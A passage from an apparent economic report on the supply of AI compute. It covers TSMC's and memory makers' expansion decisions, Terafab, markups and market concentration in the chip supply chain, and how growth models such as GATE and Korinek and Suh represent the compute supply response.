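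In January, when an analyst asked whether AI was a bubble, Wei answered that he was "also very nervous about it" and that investing more than $50 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and asked whether they would have enough electricity. One replied that it had planned its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Wei said he did not know whether the industry could have several good years in a row.

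By July Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, with a possible dip on the way. TSMC raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion and announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the planned total there to $265 billion. Wei attributed the higher budget to rising demand and rising tool prices, so some of the extra money did not add capacity. He would not give a schedule for the Arizona spending because it depended on the market. TSMC can secure land and permits now and decide later how fast to build, which keeps most of the value of waiting.

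In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital spending budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It had nearly 20 fabs under construction, according to the transcript in 张's Chinese report, *台积电法说会*. Its plans for the next several years include 13 advanced chip and packaging fabs in Taiwan and five or six fabs abroad. Four of the projects will make chips with the 3-nanometre process, which most AI chips used in 2026.

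| 3-nanometre fab | Planned start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab announced in October | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

None of them will produce anything in 2026. Until they open, TSMC is getting more 3-nanometre wafers by converting 5-nanometre machines and raising the output of existing lines. Its 3-nanometre capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and is expected to reach 180,000 by the end of 2026 and 210,000 by the middle of 2027, according to press figures collected by 정 (2026) in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*. But a converted line stops making 5-nanometre chips, so total capacity grows much more slowly. TSMC said in October that its capacity had historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each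 year, 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

### Caution or physical limits?

One explanation for the unchanged budget is that TSMC is too cautious. It discounts its customers' forecasts. It also bears the loss if it builds too much, while its customers bear most of the loss if it builds too little. Shareholders do not push it to build faster. Qasim and Tyagi (2026) noted in *TSMC postQ* that higher capital spending weighed on investor sentiment in July, despite strong results.

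TSMC also has little reason to fear losing customers quickly. Wei said in January that a customer needs two or three years to design a product for a new manufacturing technology, and one or two more to reach large volumes. In terms of the example, TSMC is closer to the 97 percent threshold than to the 73 percent one.

Some of TSMC's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation. It normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but it is now building more 3-nanometre fabs years after that generation entered production. By October it was sending its own teams to inspect data-centre construction and power supply in the United States. These checks are a substitute for waiting, because they let TSMC learn sooner some of what it would otherwise have to wait to find out. Wei also said that TSMC did not want to leave business to others.

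The other explanation is that money can't buy much more capacity at the moment. In October, TSMC described the supply of chipmaking tools as tight. ASML's sales of new lithography machines rose from 86 in the second quarter to 113 in the third, but the company still expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026). TSMC says developing a new generation of technology, building the capacity and reaching high volumes now takes five to seven years.

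TSMC's own statements are also some evidence against this explanation. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans because it prepares with toolmakers well in advance. But that means only that TSMC can get the tools for the fabs it has chosen to build, not that it could get enough for a much larger plan.

The October decision is weak evidence either way. TSMC had already committed most of its 2026 spending, and a fab started with two and a half months of the year left could not have added to 2026 sales. The higher sales forecast was for 2026, while the budget pays for capacity that will be used in later years, as in Kydland and Prescott's model. TSMC did plan to invest more in later years. On the same day, it announced the additional Tainan fab and repeated that it would spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous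 three years. Analysts on average expected it to spend $75 billion in 2027, about a fifth more than the midpoint of its 2026 range, and UBS expected $90 billion.

The two explanations are also connected. Toolmakers, like chipmakers, must decide whether to expand, and they do so only when they trust their customers' orders. If TSMC had ordered more in 2023 and 2024, ASML and others would have had a reason to expand earlier, and tools might be easier to get now. Limited tool supply is therefore probably the main constraint on TSMC's expansion in 2026 and 2027, but past caution helps explain why supply is so tight. TSMC can still choose how much capacity to open in 2029 or later.

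TSMC's management can't tell whether its current plans are large enough. According to 박, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei was more guarded on the same call. He said he could not judge whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their demand while TSMC expanded.

### Memory makers and Terafab

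Memory makers, which were hit harder by the last slump, have reacted to the shortage in much the same way. Samsung stopped work on P5, a large fab in Pyeongtaek, in early 2024 and resumed it in November 2025, with production planned for 2028. By building in stages, Samsung avoided buying machines for a market that might not recover, but when demand returned, the new capacity was still more than two years away. In December 2025, Micron raised its planned investment for fiscal year 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion, nearly three times what it had spent in 2023.

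Buyers have more reason to share the risk of building new capacity with a memory maker than with TSMC, because they can't count on a memory maker to build based on its own forecast of AI demand. Buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which would share that risk. Their money would also cover the machines, the part of the cost that Samsung put off at P5.

A more drastic answer to the same problem is for a customer to build the fab itself. SpaceX and Tesla, both led by Elon Musk, plan to do this with Terafab, a chip complex in Grimes County, Texas. The first phase involves more than $16.8 billion of planned investment, and Intel is expected to contribute expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging, according to Zhang (2026) in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab*. Alex (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, puts the full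 project at $119 billion, with test chips targeted for 2027.

A company that makes chips for its own use is more willing to build than TSMC, because it doesn't need a guarantee from a customer and suffers the loss itself if it runs short of chips. It still bears the sunk cost if demand falls, and it starts without TSMC's experience. If Wei is right that going from choosing a technology to high-volume production takes about five years, Terafab would not produce chips on a large scale until after 2030, although Intel's help could shorten this. A $30 million grant from Texas makes almost no difference, since it covers less than 0.2 percent of the first phase's cost.

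So far, the plan also leaves SpaceX and Tesla largely free to wait. Zhang cites a regulatory filing in which SpaceX says the two companies have agreed on a general framework but must still negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending commitments separately.

In October TSMC confirmed that it was in talks about using some of Terafab's capacity. If SpaceX paid for the buildings and TSMC rented space in them, TSMC could expand with less sunk cost of its own, and SpaceX would get an experienced manufacturer on its site. The two sides have not agreed on who would run the fab. Musk said his companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it, but Wei insisted that "the fab has to be run by TSMC".

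## How does market power change the price and quantity of compute?

Because TSMC has few rivals, it can insist on running a fab that someone else pays for. Having few rivals also lets a company charge more than its product costs to make. Several stages of AI chip production have only one to three major suppliers, so the price of a finished chip can include several markups. High prices reduce how much compute customers buy, but the profits can pay for better chips and attract new competitors.

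### Why a seller with few rivals charges more than cost

If many firms sell the same chip, each has to keep its price close to marginal cost (the cost of making one more chip) or lose its customers. A sole seller can charge more without losing all its customers, but to sell more chips it usually has to lower its price for everyone.

Suppose a chip seller with market power sells 100 chips at $30,000 each and would have to lower the price to $29,900 to sell one more. The extra sale brings in $29,900, but the seller earns $100 less on each of the other 100 chips, so its revenue rises by only $19,900. If a chip costs $20,000 to make, the seller won't make another, even though a buyer would pay $9,900 more than it costs.

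If $e$ is the elasticity of demand, an extra unit adds $p(1-1/e)$ to revenue. The most profitable price makes this equal to the marginal cost $c$:

$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right) = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{markup} = \frac{p}{c} = \frac{e}{e-1}$$

In the example $e$ is 3 and the markup is 1.5. If $e$ were 11, the markup would be only 1.1.

This elasticity describes the demand for one seller's product, so it is higher when customers can buy from other sellers. In a standard model where $n$ identical firms each choose how much to produce, each firm faces an elasticity $n$ times that of the whole market. With a market elasticity of 1, three firms charge 1.5 times their cost and ten firms charge 1.11 times their cost.

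A sole seller facing a price elasticity of demand below 1 can always earn more by raising its price and selling less. Demand for AI services as a whole is probably that inelastic in the short run. But a chip seller that took full advantage of this would give its customers a strong reason to find alternatives.

### Two markups in a row

In a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) cites Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies, each selling to the next, produces less and charges more than a single company that owns the whole chain.

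Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and the elasticity of demand is 3. The manufacturer charges a designer $15,000, which is 1.5 times its cost. The designer has no other costs and applies the same markup, so it charges $22,500, or 2.25 times the cost of making the chip.

| Sellers with market power | Final price | Chips sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 1,000,000 | $0 |
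| One | $15,000 | 296,000 | $1.48bn |
| Two in a row | $22,500 | 88,000 | $1.10bn |

If only one seller adds a markup, sales fall to about 30 percent of the competitive level. If the chip manufacturer and the designer both add one, sales fall to about 9 percent. The second markup also reduces their combined profit, because the designer ignores the sales the manufacturer loses when the final price rises.

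Both companies can therefore gain by agreeing on a quantity as well as a price. They would choose 296,000 chips and divide the larger profit, perhaps through a fixed payment. This agreement removes one markup, but final customers still pay the other.

SK Hynix has agreed on the price and volume of its 2027 HBM with its main customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). It also has long-term agreements with 14 customers, which usually last five years (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Under these agreements, the price follows the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits to back their orders. The contracts limit how far the price can rise, but they don't bring it down to cost.

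SK Hynix may be charging less than it could. 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that the company said in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply. If the elasticity of demand were 1, the price would have to double to bring demand down to supply, though some of this demand may be over-ordering. Suppliers may also become less restrained. TSMC has begun to assert its bargaining power more openly, according to supply-chain sources in Chen (2026), *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*.

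The two-seller example exaggerates the effect of most markups on AI chips because it assumes the designer pays for only one input. Akimitsu points out that a 1 percent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1 percent times the input's share of that cost. With Epoch AI's cost shares for late 2025, a 10 percent rise in the price of memory would raise the cost of a chip's components by about 6 percent, while the same rise for logic dies would raise it by about 1.4 percent. Markups on memory therefore affect buyers of compute much more than markups on logic dies.

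### How concentrated is each stage?

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Three firms with shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent give an index of 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

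| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Most advanced logic chips | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,400 | 1.3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% together | 1,410 | 7 |
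| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 9 |

Most of these are market estimates for 2025, and the two "at least" figures are the squares of the largest shares. The memory figure may already be out of date, since the research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

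High market concentration doesn't prove that a firm is overcharging. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a firm may win a large share by being more efficient. TSMC probably owes much of its share to better manufacturing. Even so, its customers now have few other suppliers to choose from.

### What the companies' profit margins show

A company's gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. Its operating margin is the share left after it also pays for research, sales and administration.

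| Company | Quarter ending | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October 2026 | 74.8% | 67% |
| TSMC | September 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| SK Hynix | September 2026 | above 80% | 80% |

The Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's own results, and the TSMC figures from *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) gives only SK Hynix's operating margin, which is necessarily lower than its gross margin. TSMC's margin has grown a lot during the AI boom. For the last quarter of 2023, TSMC (2023) forecast a gross margin of 51.5 to 53.5 percent.

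Nvidia's gross margin implies that its prices are about four times its average production cost, but its markup over marginal cost may differ. Suppose a chipmaker sells a wafer for $20,000, spends $4,000 on materials and electricity to make it, and records another $4,000 in depreciation on machines it already owns. The gross margin is 60 percent, but the markup over marginal cost depends on whether the factory is running at full capacity.

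| State of the factory | Cost of supplying one more wafer | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| Some machines are idle | $4,000 | 5 |
| All machines are busy, and another customer offers $19,000 | $19,000 | 1.05 |

When a factory is full, selling a wafer to one customer means not selling it to another, so the real cost of the sale is the other customer's offer. A gross margin can therefore be far below or far above what the markup would imply.

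Margins also change for reasons unrelated to market power. TSMC's gross margin fell between the second and third quarters of 2026 because it shipped more chips made with its new 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Nvidia's production costs include the profit TSMC and the memory makers earn on sales to it, so Nvidia's margin understates the total markup on a chip.

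A chipmaker needs some margin above production cost to pay for research, but research spending explains little of Nvidia's margin. Nvidia's total operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or 8 percent of revenue.

### Market power or scarcity?

The same three companies dominated the memory industry when Micron was selling below cost after the 2022 slump and when SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit in 2026. Much of that profit must therefore come from scarcity. Even highly competitive firms would charge far more than their production costs if every factory were full and customers still wanted more.

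While factories are full, a chip designer's markup has little effect on the quantity of compute and mostly determines who profits from the shortage. If packaging plants can handle only 600,000 chips, a lower price for Nvidia's chips would lengthen the queue but not increase the number made.

Over several years, market power can reduce the quantity of compute by discouraging new capacity. TSMC already sells most of the world's advanced wafers, so building another fab would lower the price it gets for all of them. Chip designers' markups further weaken its incentive to build. Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue, and logic dies make up only about 14 percent of the cost of a chip's components. TSMC therefore gets only 3 or 4 cents for logic dies from every dollar that customers pay Nvidia, but it would bear most of the loss if a new fab stood idle.

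It is hard to tell whether a chipmaker is holding back capacity to keep prices high or because it fears a slump. 권 and 박 report that SK Hynix plans to finish the shells of new fabs early, open their cleanrooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. A cautious company with many competitors might do the same. SK Hynix also expects to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026, so it is not simply keeping its profits.

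### Do high margins slow supply growth or speed it up?

A high margin can pay for research that leads to better chips. Nvidia's operating expenses rose 57 percent in a year, but its revenue rose 103 percent. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, about three times its operating expenses. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won, or $75 billion, for 2026, more than TSMC's budget for new capacity and equipment that year. Slightly lower profits would probably not have forced either company to cut research or investment.

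The expectation of profit matters more, because a chip designer would never recover the cost of its research if competitors could immediately force the price of a new chip down to its production cost. Some markup is therefore necessary for progress, but it doesn't follow that a gross margin of 75 percent produces more progress than one of 50 percent.

High margins also give large customers a reason to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do. Suppose Nvidia charges $40,000 for a chip. A cloud company can spend $1 billion to design its own chip, which costs $15,000 to make but does half as much work. Replacing one Nvidia chip then takes two of its own, which cost $30,000, so the company saves $10,000 per replacement, ignoring the extra electricity. It recovers the design cost after replacing 100,000 Nvidia chips. A company that needs a million Nvidia chips would save $9 billion overall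 by designing its own, while one that needs 50,000 is better off buying from Nvidia.

If Nvidia lowered its price to $30,000, the saving would disappear. The threat of entry can therefore hold prices down even if few customers enter, and small customers benefit too if Nvidia charges everyone the same price.

Nvidia's sales are weak evidence that large customers are using alternatives to its chips. In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, its data-centre revenue from the largest cloud companies was $60.1 billion, while revenue from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses was $47.5 billion, up 195 percent in a year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Total data-centre revenue grew 110 percent, which implies that sales to the largest cloud companies grew by only about 70 percent. The difference in growth could reflect Google's growing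 purchases of TPUs, or simply an increase in the number of smaller customers.

New chip designs need the same wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia's. While those inputs are scarce, a custom chip mostly replaces an Nvidia chip, and it increases total compute only if it gets more work out of the same inputs. Competition can then lower chip designers' margins while TSMC and the memory makers keep charging more.

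Nvidia may be starting to feel this pressure. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72 percent in the next quarter, and rising costs have led it to revise its pricing strategy for the following fiscal year (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

Nvidia's supply commitments also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, enough to cover more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate. These commitments give suppliers more confidence to build, but they can also tie up scarce capacity that competing designers need.

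### What happens when a model leaves out markups?

*GATE* has a social planner choose how much compute to build, which avoids "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". The planner counts the labour, materials and machines that go into a chip as costs, but not the markup, which moves money from buyers to shareholders without using up resources.

*GATE* bases its benchmark for hardware costs on the H100's market price of about $30,000, which includes Nvidia's profit. If supplying the chip took only $10,000 of resources, the model's planner would be paying three times what it should for compute. The model would then be treating the markup as a physical cost, even though it leaves out the companies that set markups.

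This also affects how a modeller interprets falling prices. The number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides is

$$H = \frac{h}{\mu c}$$

where $h$ is the number of operations that one chip performs in a year, $c$ is its marginal cost and $\mu$ is the markup. $H$ rises if chips improve or become cheaper to make, but it also rises if the markup falls.

If a chip costs $10,000 to make and competition lowers its price from $40,000 to $20,000 over three years, compute per dollar doubles, or grows by 26 percent a year, although the chip is the same. A modeller who mistook this for technical progress might expect it to continue. But even if the markup disappeared, compute per dollar could double only once more.

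Rising markups hide progress in the same way. If TSMC's costs and product mix had stayed the same, the rise in its gross margin since late 2023 would mean its prices had risen by about 40 percent. Alternatively, its production costs could have fallen by almost 30 percent while its prices stayed the same, leaving customers with none of the benefit.

The effect of a constant markup depends on the rest of the model. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a markup that raised the price of equipment to 1.5 times its cost would reduce the amount firms want by about 46 percent. If the compute stock still grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach any given size about eight months later. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where people use output to buy more AI workers, the same markup would permanently lower growth from 30 percent a year to about 23 percent at the same saving rate.

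## How do growth models represent the supply response?

Growth models can't include every fab, contract and markup, so they represent the supply of compute with one or two equations. Some treat compute as ordinary capital that people buy with their savings, some give it a supply curve, and others set a rule for how fast spending on compute can grow. In the growth model *GATE*, new compute instead becomes more expensive the faster the economy adds it.

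### Capital bought with savings

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the standard equation for capital:

$$\dot{K} = F(K, L; I) - C - \delta K$$

Here $F$ is output, $C$ is consumption and $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out. Output that households don't consume becomes capital at once, at the same unit cost whether the economy expands its capital stock by 1 percent or 100 percent. Only households' willingness to save limits the supply of capital. National accounts provide the data for such a model, mainly saving rates and depreciation.

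The index $I$ marks the most complex task that machines can do, where complexity is measured by the compute a task requires. It grows at a fixed rate, in line with Moore's law, the observation that chip performance doubles about every two years. The number of machines is endogenous because it depends on saving, but saving does not affect how fast machines become able to do more complex tasks.

Korinek and Suh also prove that, if the economy doesn't start with too much capital, output and wages must lie between the paths they would follow under two extreme supply responses. On the lower path, capital never increases. On the upper path, capital always adjusts instantly to the level where its return just covers depreciation and people's impatience.

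The example below applies their equations to invented numbers. Machines can do 50 percent of all tasks at first and 80 percent later, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and investors require a return of 10 percent a year before depreciation.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 80%, capital fixed | 5.3 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
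| 80%, capital adjusts at once | 47 | 18.7 | 14 |

The same advance in automation cuts the wage by almost half if capital stays fixed, but multiplies it by five if capital adjusts at once. Full automation would bring the wage to 1 in both cases, so the supply response greatly affects the wage during the transition but not its final level.

In an extension, Korinek and Suh treat compute as capital that can do only newly automated tasks. When AI can suddenly do many new tasks, the economy has no compute for them yet. A unit of compute then earns as much as the worker it replaces, and all investment goes into compute. Wages fall until compute has replaced everyone in the new tasks, and then rise again. Meanwhile, the return on compute drops to that of other capital.

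This version explains why compute can be very profitable for a while, but savings are still the only limit on how fast it accumulates. By the figures in *GATE*, the world saves about 27 percent of its $110 trillion output, or $30 trillion a year. In the extension, all $30 trillion could go into compute in the first year. That is about 40 times what the five largest American technology investors are expected to spend in 2026.

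Trammell and Korinek consider an even simpler case, in which machines build more machines without human help:

$$\dot{K} = sAK - dK$$

where $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, $s$ is the saving rate and $d$ is depreciation. The stock grows by $sA - d$ a year, however large it already is.

Chips don't build chips, but for compute $A$ could stand for a chip's yearly earnings divided by the price of a new chip. If a chip earns $20,000 a year and costs $30,000, $A$ is about 0.67. With a saving rate of 30 percent and depreciation of 10 percent, the stock of chips grows by 10 percent a year. If a rush to buy chips doubled their price, $A$ would fall to 0.33 and growth would stop. The equation leaves out this price effect because $A$ doesn't depend on how many machines people want to buy.

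In discussing automated research, Trammell and Korinek write that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. They expect that this number could grow a great deal before a shortage of people to build chips limited it, because information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American output. That small share shows that the economy could afford many more chips, but factories might still be unable to make them quickly.

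### A supply curve with one elasticity

Esposito and Zhang let the price of compute respond to demand. Their supply curve, $X = \kappa p^{\eta}$, follows from an assumption about how much ordinary output it takes to supply $X$ units of compute:

$$\Psi(X) = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,\kappa^{-1/\eta}\,X^{1+1/\eta}$$

Each extra unit takes more resources than the one before, and the price equals the cost of the last unit. Since buyers pay that price for every unit, suppliers profit on the cheaper ones. This profit is a fraction $1/(1+\eta)$ of their revenue, where $\eta$ is the elasticity of supply. The fraction is half at an elasticity of 1, which Esposito and Zhang use in their main case, and 80 percent at an elasticity of 0.25. Households own the suppliers, so the profit returns to them as income.

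In the main experiment, AI suddenly gets 50 percent more work out of each unit of compute, and starting a new project takes entrepreneurs less effort. After 15 years, consumption is 6.5 percent higher than it would have been without these changes. The gain is 5.7 percent if the elasticity of supply is 0.25 and 8.0 percent if it is 4.

These results use the same supply curve in the first week as in the fifteenth year. If demand fell back to its old level, the quantity would too, even though the extra chips would still exist. The higher elasticities seem more appropriate for a result 15 years ahead, because chipmakers would have had time to build several generations of fabs.

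Estimating $\eta$ requires more than data on prices and quantities, because $\kappa$ changes too. Suppose the price of compute rises by 26 percent and the quantity by 59 percent. If $\kappa$ stayed constant, the elasticity is 2. But if better chip designs would have raised the quantity by 40 percent at the old price, the elasticity is only about 0.55.

Suppliers' profits are also evidence of how elastic supply is. If suppliers kept two-thirds of their revenue as profit, the formula would give an elasticity of 0.5. But market power also raises profits, so this method would underestimate the elasticity.

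### Rules for how fast spending can grow

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The best guess in the version Open Philanthropy published is that training the second AI requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. The answer therefore depends heavily on how fast people buy compute.

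The Full Takeoff Model has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that part of the output pays for more compute. In the model, people "wake up" to the economic potential of AI at some point, and investment starts to grow faster. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes the resulting feedback, in which better AI automates more tasks, this automation attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research, and both lead to better AI.

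Compute thus responds to progress in AI, but the modeller chooses how fast spending grows before and after the wake-up. Firms in the model don't decide how much to buy by comparing the price of chips with what the chips will earn. The chosen growth rates therefore have to reflect every obstacle to expansion, from cautious investors to slow construction.

The choice matters a great deal. In the model's simulations, the median time between the two levels of AI is 3.6 years. A 10,000-fold increase over that period would require about 13-fold growth a year, while the world's compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. Better algorithms would have to make up much of the difference, and developers could also devote a larger share of their compute to the biggest training run.

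Growth rules are easy to compare with data. Investment by the five large American technology companies grew by about 21 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. Current forecasts imply growth of 83 percent a year from 2024 to 2026, which looks very much like a wake-up. But if investment kept growing at that rate, it would exceed the output of the United States about six years later, so the rule also needs a ceiling. These growth rates also don't show how much the companies would have spent if chips had cost twice as much.

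To replace the rule with an estimated response, a modeller would need to know how better AI affects the money available for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists two kinds of data that would help: AI firms' revenue over time and credible estimates of how their financing costs change as their models improve.

### Costs that rise with speed

*GATE* has the most detailed supply side of these models. A planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, compute, other capital, and research on hardware and software. Compute determines both which tasks AI can do and how much of each it does. Slow growth in the compute supply therefore delays new abilities as well as their use, unlike in Korinek and Suh's model.

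Spending on new compute is

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\, a\, H}\left[\left(1 + \frac{a\, I_q H}{Q}\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

where $Q$ and $H$ are again the compute stock and the yearly operations per dollar of hardware. $I_q$ is what the new compute would cost if rapid expansion were no more expensive than slow expansion, and $I_Q$ is what it does cost. The timescale $a$ is 2 years and the exponent $\chi$ is 4, unless the user changes these presets. The stock follows the equation given earlier, $\dot{Q} = I_q H - 0.3\,Q$.

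Let $x$ be gross yearly additions as a fraction of the stock, so that $x = I_qH/Q$. Differentiating $I_Q$ with respect to $I_q$ gives the cost of the last unit relative to its cost without friction:

$$\frac{dI_Q}{dI_q} = (1 + ax)^{\chi-1} = (1+2x)^3$$

*GATE* has no market prices, but in a competitive market the price would equal this marginal cost. The elasticity of yearly additions with respect to the price, with $Q$ and $H$ held fixed, would then be

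$$\frac{d\ln x}{d\ln (1+2x)^3} = \frac{1+2x}{6x}$$

| Additions as a share of the stock | Cost of the last unit | Average cost | Elasticity of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 8 | 3.75 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 27 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 200% | 125 | 39 | 0.42 |

Both costs in the table are multiples of the frictionless cost. If the economy tries to double its compute within a year, before depreciation, the last unit costs 27 times as much as it would without friction, and 90 percent of all spending covers the extra cost of expanding so quickly. *GATE* uses a much milder formula for other capital, under which the last unit would cost only twice the frictionless cost.

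Adjustment costs apply to replacement as well as expansion. An economy that loses 30 percent of its compute each year and only replaces that loss still pays 4.1 times the frictionless cost for the last unit. As expansion speeds up, the supply elasticity falls towards one-third rather than zero, so a buyer with enough money can always get more compute this year.

Unlike a static curve, this approach lets supply become more responsive over time as the stock grows. If the stock is 100 units and the economy adds 100 a year, the last unit added costs 27 times the frictionless cost. Once the stock reaches 200, adding 100 a year expands it by only half, and the multiple falls to 8.

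*GATE* sets an absolute limit on usable compute because computers give off heat. The default limit is 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations a year, about 400 million times what the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could perform, so it does not affect the model's near-term projections.

### Where the numbers come from

The presets are based on little evidence. Economists often assume that adjustment costs for ordinary capital rise with the square of investment, an exponent of 2. Epoch AI judged that chip production is harder to expand and chose 4, with a plausible range of 3 to 5.

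The timescale comes from a study of construction times for 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020. These times measure how long buyers must wait, but they don't determine $a$, which sets how steeply costs rise. For example, a fab could take two years to build and cost very little extra, or open sooner at enormous expense.

The range for the timescale is 1 to 4 years. When additions equal the stock, the last unit costs between 4 and 625 times the frictionless cost across the two ranges combined. The elasticity varies much less, from 1 to about 0.3. A user can therefore be fairly confident that the model makes supply inelastic during a rapid expansion, but cannot be confident about how expensive that expansion would be.

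The description of the timescale also contains an error that could mislead users. With a timescale of one year and quadratic costs, the equation implies that if spending equals the value of the whole stock, about 73 percent of it turns into compute and 27 percent is lost to adjustment costs. The description puts the loss at around 70 percent. With the actual presets, the loss is 63 percent.

The frictionless cost is hard to observe. The H100 price used to calculate $H$ includes Nvidia's profit and may also include a scarcity premium, because buyers paid that price during a rapid expansion. Any such premium is counted twice, once in the supposedly frictionless cost and again in the adjustment cost.

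The 30 percent depreciation rate comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 18,688 graphics chips and ran from 2012 to 2019. The chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The replacement records discussed earlier suggest that newer chips fail far less often. Obsolescence lowers a chip's resale value, but a chip that has lost 30 percent of its value still performs as many operations as before, so obsolescence should reduce $Q$ only when owners retire their chips.

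If the stock lost only 10 percent a year, additions of 10 percent would keep it constant, and the last unit would cost 1.7 times the frictionless cost instead of 4.1 times.

### What the equations leave out

The table compares the four approaches.

| Treatment of compute | What responds | What stays fixed | Data that could set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital bought with savings | Quantity | Cost of new capital in terms of output | Saving rates, hardware prices, depreciation |
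| Supply curve | Price and quantity | Elasticity and scale of supply | Prices and quantities after a shift in demand |
| Growth rule | Spending and quantity | Growth rates before and after the wake-up | Past growth in spending |
| Adjustment cost | Quantity, marginal cost and the cost of later expansion | Shape of the cost curve | Costs at different rates of expansion |

None of these growth models includes the factories (fabs) that make chips. *GATE* comes closest, but it uses the stock of installed chips as a stand-in for the industry's capacity. If owners scrapped half of their chips, new ones would become much more expensive in the model, even though no fab had closed.

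The same shortcut distorts the effect of better chips. Suppose additions are half of the stock, and a new design doubles what each chip can do while factories keep making the same number of chips. *GATE* treats this as the stock expanding twice as fast, so the cost of the last chip rises from 8 to 27 times the frictionless cost. Even with each chip doing twice as much, each extra operation becomes about 69 percent more expensive. But in a real shortage, a better design is one of the few ways to get more compute from the same wafers.

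An adjustment cost also can't fully replace a construction delay. With the presets in *GATE*, doubling the price would immediately raise yearly additions from 30 percent of the stock to 51 percent. But if the extra chips needed a new fab, additions would stay close to 30 percent for at least two years, whatever buyers paid.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) treats delay and cost separately:

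$$\dot{q} = \iota - \mu q, \qquad \dot{C} = \mu q - s(C) - \Gamma(\dot{C})$$

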